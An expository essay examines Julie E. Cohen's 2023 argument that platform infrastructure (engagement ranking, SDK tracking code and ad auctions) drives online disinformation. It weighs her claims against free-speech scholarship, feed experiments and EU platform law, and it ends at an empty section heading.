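# Julie E. Cohen on the Digital Public Sphere as Infrastructure

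## The essay and the free-speech thinking it criticises

Julie E. Cohen is an American legal scholar who holds a chair in law and technology at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. She worked as an intellectual-property litigator before she began teaching, and Georgetown Law lists her subjects as surveillance, data protection, intellectual property and information platforms. Her 2019 book *Between Truth and Power* is about law's role in building an economy that runs on data.

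Cohen (2023), in *Infrastructuring the Digital Public Sphere*, brought that background to the debate over online speech. The forty-page essay appeared in a special issue of the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*. It examines platforms, which she defines as intermediaries that use data-driven algorithms and standard technical connections to link their users. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok are examples. She argues that the way platforms collect data, rank content and sell advertising contributes heavily to the disinformation, hatred and harassment people encounter there. In her view, lawyers who ask mainly who controls which posts will overlook those causes and so miss some of the best opportunities for regulation.

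### The public sphere and American speech law

The term "public sphere" comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who published his history of the idea in 1962. As lawyers inherited it, the term means an imagined space where anyone may enter and speak, arguments win or lose on their merits, and no ruler decides the outcome. American theorists disagree about how merit becomes apparent. In the deliberative version, which Cohen associates with the legal scholar Robert Post, citizens reason together. In the marketplace version, for which she cites Lillian BeVier, ideas compete for acceptance as goods compete for buyers.

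Few people take either version for a description of real life. Habermas himself thought the liberal model did not fit an industrial mass democracy, and Cohen grants that all but a privileged few have always had unequal access to public debate and an unequal hearing within it. She is interested in the ideal's influence despite this, and calls it an "imaginary", a shared picture that supplies both assumptions about how communication works and a standard for judging it. The Supreme Court drew on this picture in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), when it described the internet as "the modern public square" and struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social-networking sites. Franks (2021), in *Beyond the Public Square*, objects that real squares have long favoured the powerful, and that platforms are businesses whose relationship with the public is commercial.

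The First Amendment stops government from abridging speech, but it does not bind private companies, and it protects many of their choices about the speech they host. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), as Franks explains, the Supreme Court held that a private body does not count as part of the government merely because it hosts other people's speech. So if Facebook deletes a user's post, the user ordinarily has no First Amendment claim against Facebook, while Facebook may well have one against a government that orders it to restore the post. A federal statute, Section 230, also shields online services from liability both for carrying what their users post and for taking it down. Lawyers disagree about how far it covers the ranking of posts.

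### Ownership and control

Cohen's criticism starts from something she thinks free-speech scholars got right. In the twentieth century, newspaper chains, broadcasters and cable companies decided who reached a mass audience, and scholars learned to study who owned those companies, how advertising paid for them and how the state licensed them. When the internet arrived, the same scholars saw that owners could now control speech item by item. Cohen argues that this history left scholars in the habit of treating ownership of the means of communication and control over particular pieces of content as the main variables of expressive freedom.

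If the facility is an inert input that carries whatever its owner lets through, then content must be governed separately from the facility, through decisions to block or remove particular messages because of what they say or who sent them. On this view, content governance is reduced to content moderation, which covers decisions to remove, label, demote or restore particular posts or accounts. Content governance is broader, which matters for Cohen's argument. It includes everything that determines which content circulates, including ranking, data collection and the pricing of advertisements.

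The third step adds the law's sharp distinction between public and private power. American lawyers assume that government should neither make moderation decisions nor influence them, with a few narrow exceptions. On this view, the main dangers are censorship, companies so dominant that exclusion from them silences a speaker, and "jawboning", meaning informal pressure from officials on companies to take speech down. The preferred remedy for dominance is competition, using concepts borrowed from antitrust law.

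She finds these premises beneath proposals that look opposed. Some scholars want the government to impose no duties on platforms, because nobody can identify illegal content perfectly and regulation tends to entrench the largest firms. Others would bar platforms from discriminating among viewpoints. A third group, drawing on human-rights law, would require platforms to explain their removals and hear appeals. All three positions concern who may remove what content, and on what terms.

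Cohen then points to two facts about platforms that this way of thinking handles badly. One is organisational. Moderators work inside large bureaucracies, which always make some mistakes, so the rate and direction of error matter more than any single case. Moderators' decisions also only partly determine which posts people see, because other departments have different aims, such as growth and revenue, and a platform's content governance is the sum of what all its departments do. A firm can remove material conscientiously while its other departments push the same kind of material to new readers.

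Cohen also writes that scholars have had much more trouble treating the harms of removing too little content, rather than too much, as something the law can recognise, even as evidence of damage to public health, elections, marginalised groups and teenagers' mental health has piled up. The premises help to explain why. A wrongful removal has a known victim and a known act, whereas a post that stays up may hurt thousands of people slightly or a few people badly, and a private company that leaves it there has infringed nobody's constitutional right. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek told Hendrix (2022), on the technology policy podcast *The Sunday Show*, about one quarterly report of the Oversight Board, the body that Facebook created to review its decisions. In that report, people appealing the removal of their own content outnumbered people who wanted someone else's content removed by twenty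 to one. She saw no reason to think that Facebook was twenty times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. People fight harder for their own posts, so a system that relies on individual appeals will mostly receive appeals from people whose posts were removed.

The other fact, a technical one, is that platforms mostly moderate by degrees, although the words "control" and "censorship" suggest a choice between allowing speech and blocking it. Platforms can rank a post higher or lower, hide it from others without telling its author, attach a warning, or cut off its advertising income, and they can do the same to whole accounts and feeds. They could also act against repeat offenders in ways that nobody thinks of as moderation, such as ending a syndication deal or restricting an app, though Cohen says that they generally do not. Facebook has shown how large these adjustments can be. Before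 certain elections, and around the trial over George Floyd's death, it slowed the spread of posts across the platform with what it called break-glass measures. Douek told Hendrix that an obvious question is why Facebook does not do this all the time. The platforms answer that such measures also catch harmless and valuable speech, but outsiders cannot measure how much without data that the companies hold.

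Cohen criticises how companies describe their ranking systems in court. In Section 230 litigation, she says, they argue that ranking expresses an editorial opinion, that it is a neutral tool, and that it gives users what their behaviour shows they want. Lawyers work hard to reconcile these claims. Drawing on her earlier book, she also objects to the word "moderation" because it credits firms with restraint and turns attention away from why the flow of content was immoderate in the first place.

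A defender of the older view can fairly answer some of this criticism by saying that a company that halves the audience for a post still has partial control over it, which a theory about control can cover. The theory is harder to apply to a setting that singles out no post or person but changes what millions of people read, such as a rule that ranks everything by how likely users are to click. Cohen uses the idea of infrastructure to describe such cases.

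### Two accounts of infrastructure

When free-speech scholars do discuss infrastructure, Cohen says, they tend to cite the law professor Brett Frischmann, whose 2012 book treats it as an economic category. In her summary, an infrastructural resource has three traits: many people can use it at once without using it up, at least within some range; people want it chiefly for what they can do with it; and it serves as an input to a wide variety of private, public and social goods. A road, for example, has all three. Until it becomes congested, one more car barely slows the others, people value it mainly because it lets them travel, and they use it for purposes as different as haulage and funerals. Much of the value appears later and elsewhere, in activities whose benefits the owner cannot fully charge for, so a sound policy has to consider the uses that access makes possible as well as the cost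 of supply.

Cohen admires this account but finds it limited for her purpose. It focuses more on who gets access to a shared resource, and at what price, than on how the resource organises the activity of people who already have access.

Cohen draws on Star and Ruhleder's (1996) *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, which followed the development of the Worm Community System, software meant to link about 1,400 scientists who studied a tiny nematode. Over three years, Star and Ruhleder interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists at 25 laboratories. Most of those they spoke to liked the system, but most never signed on. A few made it part of their daily work, while others turned to early World Wide Web tools. Because the same software was infrastructure in some laboratories and only a curiosity in others, its technical properties could not determine whether it was infrastructure.

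Star and Ruhleder therefore suggest that the useful question is "when", not "what", is an infrastructure. To a cook, a water system is a working part of making dinner. To a plumber it is something to fix, and to a city planner it is a variable in a calculation. Infrastructure, in their account, is a relation between an arrangement and the people whose practices depend on it. They list eight features. Infrastructure sits inside other structures, reaches beyond a single site or event, embodies standards, and builds on what was there before, as optical fibre runs along old railway lines. Newcomers learn to take it for granted as they join a community. It shapes the community's habits and is shaped by them, which is how typewriter keyboards came to determine the layout of computer keyboards. It is also transparent to use and becomes visible when it breaks.

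An arrangement is "transparent" in this sense when people are so used to it that they don't notice it until it fails, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out. This is nearly the opposite of the word's meaning in law, where a demand for transparency is a demand that a company disclose something. Cohen's political conclusion is that when an arrangement works as expected, people come to regard the expectations built into it as natural, which makes it hard to criticise or redesign.

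Her best illustration compares two motorway toll systems, one that makes every car stop at a booth and one that reads a tag and debits the driver's account while the car moves at full speed. The two produce very different traffic, and she observes that over time the difference has led to more lasting changes that favour speed and seamlessness. The example is stronger than she makes it, because the same public authority could own both roads, charge the same toll on each and turn nobody away. Comparing ownership, access or price would then show no difference between the roads, which would differ only in how they handle cars. Ranking by likely engagement affects posts roughly as the toll system affects cars.

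Cohen somewhat simplifies the idea she borrows. She summarises Star and Ruhleder as holding that an arrangement becomes infrastructure when it sinks into the background. They were wary of that image, because what one group stops noticing remains an object of work for another. The ranking of a feed may go unnoticed by the person scrolling through it, but not by the engineer who adjusts it or the publisher who lost half its readers after the last adjustment. Whether platforms count as infrastructure therefore depends on whose practices are examined, and Cohen's legal essay includes no fieldwork of the kind that settled the question for the worm biologists.

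### Interface design and systems thinking

Reformers had criticised the structure of platforms before Cohen did, many of them in the language of design. They object to "dark patterns", screens that hide or frustrate certain choices, and want interfaces that present options fairly. Cohen regards this as related work with a different focus, since design implies a person looking at a screen. If a platform replaces a misleading consent box with an honest one, the user sees a fair choice, but the equipment that gathers behavioural data and adjusts the feed in real time is still running, and the fairness of the screen may make it easier to forget. She looks "downward and outward" from the screen, to the tracking code inside other companies' apps and the tools advertisers use to buy an audience.

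Douek's work is closer to Cohen's. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) criticises the view that platforms work like courts, writing rules, applying them to one post after another and hearing appeals. She argues that at the scale of a large platform this approach produces "accountability theatre". In her view, regulators should treat moderation as mass administration and examine the decisions firms make before any particular post comes up. Her examples, in her conversation with Hendrix, included how a platform works with fact-checkers, what kinds of error it prefers to risk, and how far it amplifies posts that draw strong reactions.

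Cohen thanks Douek in the essay and cites other papers of hers, but does not discuss this one. Both look beyond individual posts to the systems behind them. Douek studies how speech is administered and proposes procedures and structures for administering it better. Cohen begins further back, with the commercial arrangements that supply the data and the money. A platform could reform its moderation along Douek's lines, with published error rates and well-run partnerships, and still collect the same data and sell the same advertisements. But Douek counts amplification among the decisions that matter, so both projects deal with the feed.

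### Is the portrait fair?

Cohen writes that legal scholarship on the digital public sphere uses the word infrastructure "rarely, and most often in passing". Her footnote cites four works, three of them by Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale. Cohen's claim is inaccurate as a description of vocabulary. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, which she cites, Balkin (2018) puts "internet-infrastructure companies" at one corner of the triangle and discusses them throughout. Balkin (2014) opens the abstract of *Old School/New School Speech Regulation*, which she also cites, by describing the digital infrastructure of communication as a central instrument of speech regulation and surveillance. In *The Future of Free Expression in a Digital Age*, Balkin (2009) wrote that free speech depends on "an infrastructure of free expression", and that decisions about technology and business models would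 matter more to its future than constitutional doctrine.

Cohen is more convincing about what "infrastructure" means in these texts. In Balkin's triangle, it means a set of owners: social media firms, search engines, broadband providers, domain registrars and payment companies. He worries mainly that states will press the owners to censor and that the owners will govern their users arbitrarily, which is close to the thinking Cohen describes. But *Free Speech Is a Triangle* also treats digital surveillance and manipulation of users as a problem in its own right, and proposes making social media companies "information fiduciaries" towards them. Cohen's description barely accounts for this part of the argument.

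Douek's article started a similar dispute. Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that the "standard picture" Douek attacked did not exist. Klonick complained that Douek had built it from eight works without explaining why she chose them, and had quoted them too narrowly. From one of them, Rebecca MacKinnon's book *Consent of the Networked*, Douek quoted a line that likens Facebook's policy staff to lawmakers, judge, jury and police, but the sentences just before it describe a system of automated software and human review. Klonick mentions Cohen only in a footnote, as one of the prominent scholars Douek had left out of the picture. Her reply is therefore not evidence about Cohen's reading of the field, though it does show how easily a summary of a large literature can oversimplify the works it covers.

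Cohen guards against counterexamples better than Douek did. She writes of a "mainstream" and of what scholars have "mostly" ignored, and she names exceptions. These include two recent articles on the power that platforms derive from their infrastructure, and the lawyer Daphne Keller, who took the case for regulating the business model seriously but rejected it for fear that it would lead to censorship. Cohen also credits scholars of privacy, media and elections with having already seen the problem. Other exceptions were nearer the centre of the field. Citron and Richards (2018), in *Four Principles for Digital Expression*, called for a hard look at the digital public sphere "we actually have". Franks, writing about the First Amendment, held that platforms exist to extract attention and information, and that putting engagement first rewards harassment and falsehood.

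Balkin again fits the portrait least well. In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, a lecture he published a few months after Cohen's essay, Balkin (2023) argues that new rules on defamation or hate speech would treat symptoms, and that many of the digital public sphere's troubles arose from business models. He blames easy access to consumer data, weak consumer protection and privacy law, poor oversight and lax antitrust enforcement, and he cites Cohen's 2019 book in support. In the title of a chapter published in 2022, he had already called for reforming informational capitalism in order to reform social media. So by the time Cohen wrote, the best-known free-speech scholar in her own footnote agreed with her about the source of the trouble. But he leaves largely unexplained how data from one company's app and money from another company's advertisement change what a third person sees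 in a feed.

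## How feeds, tracking code and ad sales spread disinformation

Cohen explains the business model through three parts of a platform: the ranked feed that readers scroll through, the ready-made code that app makers build with, and the dashboard that advertisers buy through. Data and money pass between these parts, even though each looks like a separate product. Cohen argues that these connections give online communication much of its character.

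### The feed, the code and the dashboard

A platform's ranking algorithms set the order in which each user sees posts and advertisements. In Cohen's account, the platform chooses that order to keep people on the service, where they produce data that it can turn into revenue. This practice, called engagement optimisation, ranks content by how likely it is to keep users watching, clicking and sharing, using records of which kinds of content hold people's attention and who shares with whom. The order changes in real time, partly in response to what the user asks for and partly to suit the platform. Cohen cites research suggesting that these compact feeds make authoritative sources look much like any others and favour one-line jibes and displays of group loyalty over careful argument.

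Software developer kits (SDKs) let platforms collect much more data about people than they could from their own pages alone. An SDK is a package of code that saves app makers work, for example by supplying a map or a button that lets people log in with an existing account. The same code can record what people do in the app and send the record to the platform's data centres, which add it to existing profiles. It can also deliver content chosen to fit those profiles. Many apps include Google's or Apple's mapping code, which lets those companies track a phone's location continuously. Neither the developer nor the user needs to know much about how this works. Cohen says competition lawyers have written a good deal about app stores and information partnerships but relatively little about SDKs.

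The advertising dashboard lets a buyer describe an audience by category or keyword, or upload a list of existing customers or supporters for the platform to match against its own users. The platform then uses machine learning to find the people most likely to respond. Cohen cites a 2017 ProPublica investigation which found that the categories Facebook offered advertisers had included "Jew haters". Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also lets advertisers upload many slightly different versions of an ad. It shows the versions to different people and compares the responses to work out which wording suits which users.

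Advertisers buy "ad impressions" before anyone has seen the ad. Each impression represents the likelihood that one user will view it. A platform that runs its own exchange can offer better prices to advertisers who supply more precise data or let it choose which version of an ad each person sees. Elsewhere on the web, intermediaries bid against each other from second to second, and Google-controlled companies dominate every stage of the bidding. Advertisers cannot see how the platform sets a price or check that a person, not a bot, saw the ad. If bots produce many of the responses to ads, a system that learns from those responses may also learn less about people than Cohen's account requires.

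### When a provocative ad costs less

Cohen's earlier blog post, *A Systems Approach to Cheap Speech* (2022), compares the dashboard to flash trading, the automated buying and selling of shares at very high speed. Advertisers bid in automated auctions, and the platform uses the results to give better positions to ads that draw a response. In the 2023 essay, she describes this as a form of payment, in which an advertiser can pay for a good position with money, customer data or copy that users will pass on quickly.

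In a hypothetical ad auction, two advertisers want the same place in one person's feed, and the platform scores each ad by multiplying the bid by the predicted chance of a click. A health charity bids $10 a click for a sober ad about vaccines with a 1% chance of a click, so its score is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. A group that opposes vaccines bids $5 a click for an alarming ad with a 3% chance, so its score is 5 × 0.03 = 0.15. The group wins with half the charity's bid, and the charity would have had to bid more than $15 to beat it. If advertisers pay by the click, the score is the income the platform can expect from showing the ad once, so a platform with no interest in vaccines would still pick the alarming ad.

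Meta's real auction resembles this one but also takes account of an ad's quality. In a help page on how its ads use machine learning, Instagram lists three major factors in an ad's "total value score": the bid, the estimated action rate and the quality of the ad. It says that the highest bid does not always win, and that the estimate may draw on what a person does outside Meta's services, which tracking code can record. It also counts sensationalised language and "engagement bait" as signs of low quality, and says that such tactics do not improve an ad's performance. The marketing agency Power Digital writes the formula as bid times estimated action rate, plus relevance and quality. In the invented auction, a quality penalty of 0.06 would cut the alarming ad's score to 0.09 and give the place to the charity. Whether provocative ads have an advantage therefore depends on how heavily Meta weighs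 quality and how well its software recognises bait, and Instagram's page gives no figures for either.

The advertiser also chooses the "action" in the estimate. Facebook's developer page *Bidding* explains that advertisers choose a delivery goal and can pay for impressions, clicks or other actions. A shoe shop that asks for sales gains little from an ad that angers people but sells no shoes. Cohen's description fits best when the advertiser wants attention for its own sake, as the people who worry her usually do.

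### Common knowledge attacks

Cohen argues that these parts form a causal loop. An attacker uses targeting to find people who are likely to welcome a message. Her 2022 example is an ad for anti-vaccination videos aimed at people whose browsing shows an interest in conspiracy theories. Those people share the message with others like them, so it spreads beyond the audience the attacker paid to reach. Their sharing also reveals how the group is connected, which helps the platform rank and target the next message more accurately. Cohen adds that targeting by political affinity loosens the usual limits on what a campaign can say in public, presumably because the people who would object never see the message. Attackers need little money for this, and some use only ordinary posts that the ranking system promotes, without buying ads.

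To explain the political damage, Cohen borrows an idea from the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), they treat democracy as an information system and ask why the same disinformation campaigns stabilise the regime in Russia but destabilise the United States. They distinguish common political knowledge, which people in a society broadly agree on, such as how elections work, from contested political knowledge, such as what the tax rules should be. A "common knowledge attack" spreads doubt about what people need to agree on. A democracy can survive a bitter quarrel about taxes, but it is in trouble when many voters stop believing that officials count the votes honestly. An autocrat may benefit from general confusion, because opponents who cannot tell how many others agree with them find it hard to unite.

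Schneier and Farrell (2018), in *Information Attacks against Democracies*, a reposting of the same essay, urge democracies to treat attacks by insiders as seriously as attacks by foreigners. The concept of an information attack therefore covers a defeated candidate who falsely claims fraud as well as a foreign troll farm. It also suggests a rival explanation for the spread of disinformation, since a famous politician with constant television coverage has little need for an advertising dashboard. Cohen acknowledges in a footnote that politicians and mainstream news organisations are central to the spread of propaganda, and treats platforms as amplifying what they do. She does not estimate how much of the damage each causes.

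Some critics doubt that targeted advertising works well enough to matter. Cohen replies that sales are the wrong measure. Commercial advertisers buy from the large platforms because the audience is there, and they will keep doing so whether or not targeting increases sales. Attackers need only a few of their messages to spread widely and perhaps reach the newspapers. This is a reasonable answer to someone who cites poor sales figures, but it measures success by circulation instead of persuasion, and a false story can spread widely among people who already believed it. The reply also doesn't support Cohen's stronger claim that platforms are "astonishingly effective" at propagating disinformation, hate and conspiracism. Her footnote for that claim cites only a 2018 report from the research institute Data & Society.

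### What happens when researchers change the feed

Several research teams have since tested part of the loop by changing what people see and then asking about their politics. Most of these experiments concern ranking. The researchers usually measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They often use a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100.

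The best-known result went against the critics of ranked feeds. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes.

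Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo what it had already done. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the team could test switching the algorithm on as well as off. Switching it off did not change political attitudes, which matches the Meta result, but switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Neither change altered affective polarisation or party loyalty.

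The explanation seems to be whom people followed. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets. Users who saw conservative activists' posts through it began following those activists, and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. This weakens the inference from the 2020 trial that ranking has no political effect, because most people in such a trial have already spent years with a ranked feed. It also fits Cohen's view that infrastructure shapes habits, but gives less support to her claim about tribal enmity, because opinions changed without a change in hostility. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, the home institution of one of the researchers, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift, which is possible but cannot be established from seven weeks of data.

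Other researchers have kept the ranked feed and changed what it favours. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025. A browser extension moved posts that seemed likely to polarise people lower in the feed, and after ten days the gap in warmth between the parties had narrowed by about 2.1 points out of 100.

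Stray and colleagues then tried something similar on a larger scale. They divided 9,386 people between a control group and five alternative feeds, using an extension to alter Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some feeds promoted constructive posts, one of these also pushed down insults and outrage, and another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the alternative feeds reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in warmth by 1.5 points. The researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on knowledge of the news.

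A shift of 1.5 points is small, though Stray and colleagues note that it equals about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation. Under the new feeds, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes a day, but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. If a less hostile feed can hold people on X a little longer, platforms do not always need a hostile one for commercial reasons. This makes Cohen's preferred changes look less costly to platforms, but it complicates her explanation of why they have not made them.

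A simulation also casts doubt on whether ranking is needed to produce these problems. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a social network of 500 agents, each run by a language model and given a profile based on American survey data. The agents could post, repost and follow one another over 10,000 steps. They soon formed partisan clusters, and a tenth of them collected between 75% and 80% of all followers. More extreme agents tended to gain more followers and reposts, but the correlations were weak (0.11 for followers and 0.09 for reposts).

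Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. Their basic model does not quite show this, because half of each agent's timeline consisted of strangers' posts that had been heavily reposted, which is a simple kind of engagement ranking. A version that showed those posts in chronological order is a better test. The agents still clustered by party, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger, but attention became much less concentrated. The Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one user has all the followers. So within the simulation, partisan separation came from following and reposting, and ranking mainly affected how far a few accounts dominated.

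Cohen could accept some of this, since sharing is part of her loop. But the simulated network had no advertisers or tracking code, so if real people behave as the agents did, removing both would leave the clusters in place. It is hard to check whether people do behave that way. Larooij and Törnberg warn that their agents are black boxes with embedded biases, and a language model asked to play a Republican may play a stereotype. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) offer modest reassurance in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, where the effects of adding news posts to simulated users' feeds matched the direction of those in a comparable study of people. However, the two studies measured different behaviour, and Li and colleagues recommend using such agents to supplement human experiments. Effects in the same direction on interest in the news also do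 little to validate a simulated society in which users form friendships and accumulate influence.

Two of the Meta trials came closer to testing the rest of the loop, and Stray and colleagues report that neither changed political attitudes. One minimised reshared posts in people's feeds, which bears on Cohen's claim about sharing. The other removed political ads, which tests whether seeing those ads changes people, but not whether advertisers' money and data shape the system for everyone, because the dashboard kept running for all the other users. None of these experiments cut off the data that SDKs send back from other apps. Cohen's proposals on tracking code and ad pricing, which set her apart from other critics of the feed, therefore rest on the parts of her mechanism with the least experimental evidence.

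Changing the feeds of only a few thousand people also leaves the posts in circulation much the same, because their friends, the politicians they follow and the people who write for an audience still post under the old rules. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because writers would adapt to it, but their experiment could not measure this. Averages can also hide effects on small groups. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that most users rarely come across untrustworthy content, but the attacker Cohen describes looks for the minority who will welcome it.

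### The climate analogy

Cohen also rejects the objection that people have always been tribal and credulous and that platforms merely expose this. She says it makes about as much sense as denying that human activity changes the climate because there have always been storms. The climate is a connected system with tipping points, and human activity is pushing it towards greater extremes. She argues that platforms are likewise tipping societies away from an imperfect but stable democracy and towards enmity, conspiracy theories and authoritarianism, and that would-be despots, who have always existed, now have automated help.

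The climate analogy answers that objection, because an old problem can still be made worse by something new. But it also gives Cohen's argument some of the authority of climate science, which has a known physical mechanism, long temperature records and predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Cohen does not say which measurement corresponds to temperature, how much of any change platforms have caused, or where the tipping point lies. Without these details, a supporter could dismiss every disappointing experiment as short-term variation.

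Evidence about timing and from other countries could still weaken Cohen's account. Stray and colleagues estimate that American affective polarisation has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the last four decades, a period that began well before Facebook. If it rose as fast before social media as after, platforms would look more like a new setting for an old trend than its cause. A clear acceleration would fit her account, but the average doesn't show whether there was one. Her account would also be in difficulty if hostility and distrust of elections were stable or falling in many countries where people had taken up the same platforms just as eagerly.

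The best test of Cohen's mechanism would be to change the system for everyone in a region at once, including advertisers and prominent accounts, and leave it changed for years. Researchers could then measure the effect on common knowledge, for instance whether supporters of the losing side accept an election result. If engagement ranking and cross-app tracking both stopped and false claims about the vote count still spread as far and convinced as many people, that would be strong evidence against the mechanism. Facebook briefly made roughly this kind of change with its break-glass slowdowns before certain elections, so the company may already have some of the relevant data.

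## Regulating prices and data flows instead of posts

Cohen's proposals would change how platforms price advertisements and collect data, without requiring anyone to remove particular posts. She describes them in about three pages of the 2023 essay, as examples a legislature might start from, and leaves some important details open.

### Slowing the advertising market

Cohen starts with the advertising dashboard, which she considers the easiest part to regulate while respecting free speech. American reformers had mostly wanted more disclosure about ads or limits on targeting. In her 2022 blog post, she explains why limits on targeting would miss much disinformation. Many divisive ads name no candidate, so election law does not cover them, and small campaigns fall below its spending thresholds. Privacy bills usually allow companies to target people who consent, and a conspiracy theorist's followers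 may consent gladly. The bills also tend to exempt contextual advertising, in which the buyer chooses what content an ad appears beside. A vaccine opponent could then buy space next to conspiracy videos without knowing anything about the viewers.

Her first alternative is to hold ad prices steady for fixed periods, such as the half-hour or one-hour blocks that television broadcasters used for decades. In today's auctions, an ad that draws a burst of clicks can quickly win better terms. Under the proposal, it would get no discount for those clicks until the next block. She would also set price categories for different types of advertiser, modeled on the licensing of music for public performance, where a concert arena, a bar and a small shop pay different rates. A campaign group would pay the rate for its category regardless of how people reacted to its ad.

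The third proposal would require platforms to exclude bots from the ad views they count, and to submit to audits. Advertisers would no longer pay for bot views, and attackers would find it harder to get ad-placement software to treat a message as popular. Cohen knew of no jurisdiction that had proposed such a rule for advertising markets.

But a fixed price does not determine which ad gets the place. In the earlier example of a health charity competing with a group that opposes vaccines, suppose both must pay $10 a click. The platform would expect 10 cents from showing the charity's ad once and 30 cents from showing the group's alarming ad, so it would prefer the alarming ad even more strongly than before. The rule works better if advertisers pay for each view, because both ads then earn the same. The platform might still favour the ad that keeps people scrolling, unless the law also required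 a queue or a lottery. Cohen does not propose a way to allocate places.

### Keeping data on the phone

For software developer kits (SDKs), Cohen proposes that location data should flow into apps but not back out. A map app could use a phone's position to show the next turn, but could not send a record of the journey to Google or Apple. Data about how people use apps would stay on the phone in encrypted form, and platforms would need audited certificates of compliance. She defends these rules first as consumer protection. Detailed profiles help swindlers and payday lenders find people at their most vulnerable, and real-time ad auctions broadcast personal data to many possible bidders. Public debate would also benefit, because advertisers and ranking systems would have less information about whom to provoke.

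Some useful services need data to leave the device. Live traffic maps, for instance, need phones to report their location, and Cohen does not say whether anonymous totals could still be sent. It is also unclear whether the rule on behavioural data covers what people do inside Facebook's own app. If it did, Facebook could no longer rank feeds on its servers by engagement. If it covered only other companies' apps, Facebook would keep its records of what each user watches, clicks and shares, which may be all that engagement ranking needs. The narrower reading seems more likely because the discussion is about SDKs, and it would also allow contextual advertising to continue.

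She offers no equally specific rule for ranking unpaid posts, although she says platforms use ranking to continually adjust how content spreads. She raises this objection herself in the essay, then turns to Europe. She comes closer to a rule in her 2022 post, where she suggests that platforms could retrain their systems to respond differently to rapid spread, and could end Meta's Xcheck programme, which let prominent accounts break its content policies. But she gives no threshold for "rapid" and does not say how the systems should respond.

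### What the European laws cover

The European Union adopted two major laws on online platforms in 2022, and Cohen assessed them before most of their duties applied. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must explain removals, hear complaints, label ads and disclose how their recommendations work. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and health.

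Cohen calls these very good ideas but expects them to have only limited success. People who seek out disinformation will not use extra choices to avoid it, and warnings can backfire. She cites research in which labelling some false headlines made unlabelled ones seem more accurate. She also expects companies to assess risks mainly for show, because the law barely specifies which risks matter or what a platform must do about them.

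Cohen leaves out one of the DSA's firmest rules. In a footnote, she describes Article 26 as a duty to label ads and let users see and change the targeting criteria, but Article 26(3) also forbids platforms to show ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or political opinions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines for consultation on how the DSA fits with the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law (*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*). According to Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising*, the board's position is that the ban holds even when users give explicit consent. That makes the ban the kind of structural limit Cohen favours, though it covers only ads and only sensitive data.

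The *Joint Statement against Xs Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025), published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, raises doubts about compliance. Campaigners searched X's public ad archive and found major brands, public bodies and financial institutions targeting people by what appeared to be sensitive data, including sexual orientation and political opinions.

Cohen thinks more highly of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022), which applies to a few very large firms designated as gatekeepers. She praises it for separating the data these firms hold in different services, so that Google could not merge what it learns from Search with what it learns from YouTube. The DMA also entitles advertisers and publishers to daily information about prices. This disclosure leaves the pricing system unchanged, and she points out that it would not break the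 link between an ad's price and its power to spread.

Her main criticism, which concerns SDKs, is that the DMA "does not speak to data collection at all". She imagines code that sends the same data separately to each of a gatekeeper's services, so that no service needs to get it from another. Her footnote cites only points (b) and (c) of Article 5(2), on combining data and using it across services. Point (a), as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, bars gatekeepers from processing, for advertising, the personal data of people using other companies' services that rely on the gatekeeper's platform. In EU privacy law "processing" includes collection, so the DMA does cover some of the data that SDKs gather.

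Point (b) narrows the gap further, because it also forbids gatekeepers to combine their own data with data from third-party services. Facebook makes such a combination if code in a running app sends it data and it adds that data to a user's profile. Article 13 separately prohibits using technical means to get around the rules.

But none of the prohibitions in Article 5(2) apply if the user is given a specific choice and consents. Cohen's summary makes the separation of data sound absolute, although she does predict elaborate consent panels. The Act therefore covers more data than she says but protects them less firmly. By her own reasoning, the weaker protection matters more, since she doubts that individual consent can restrain a system built to collect data at scale.

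### What enforcement has changed

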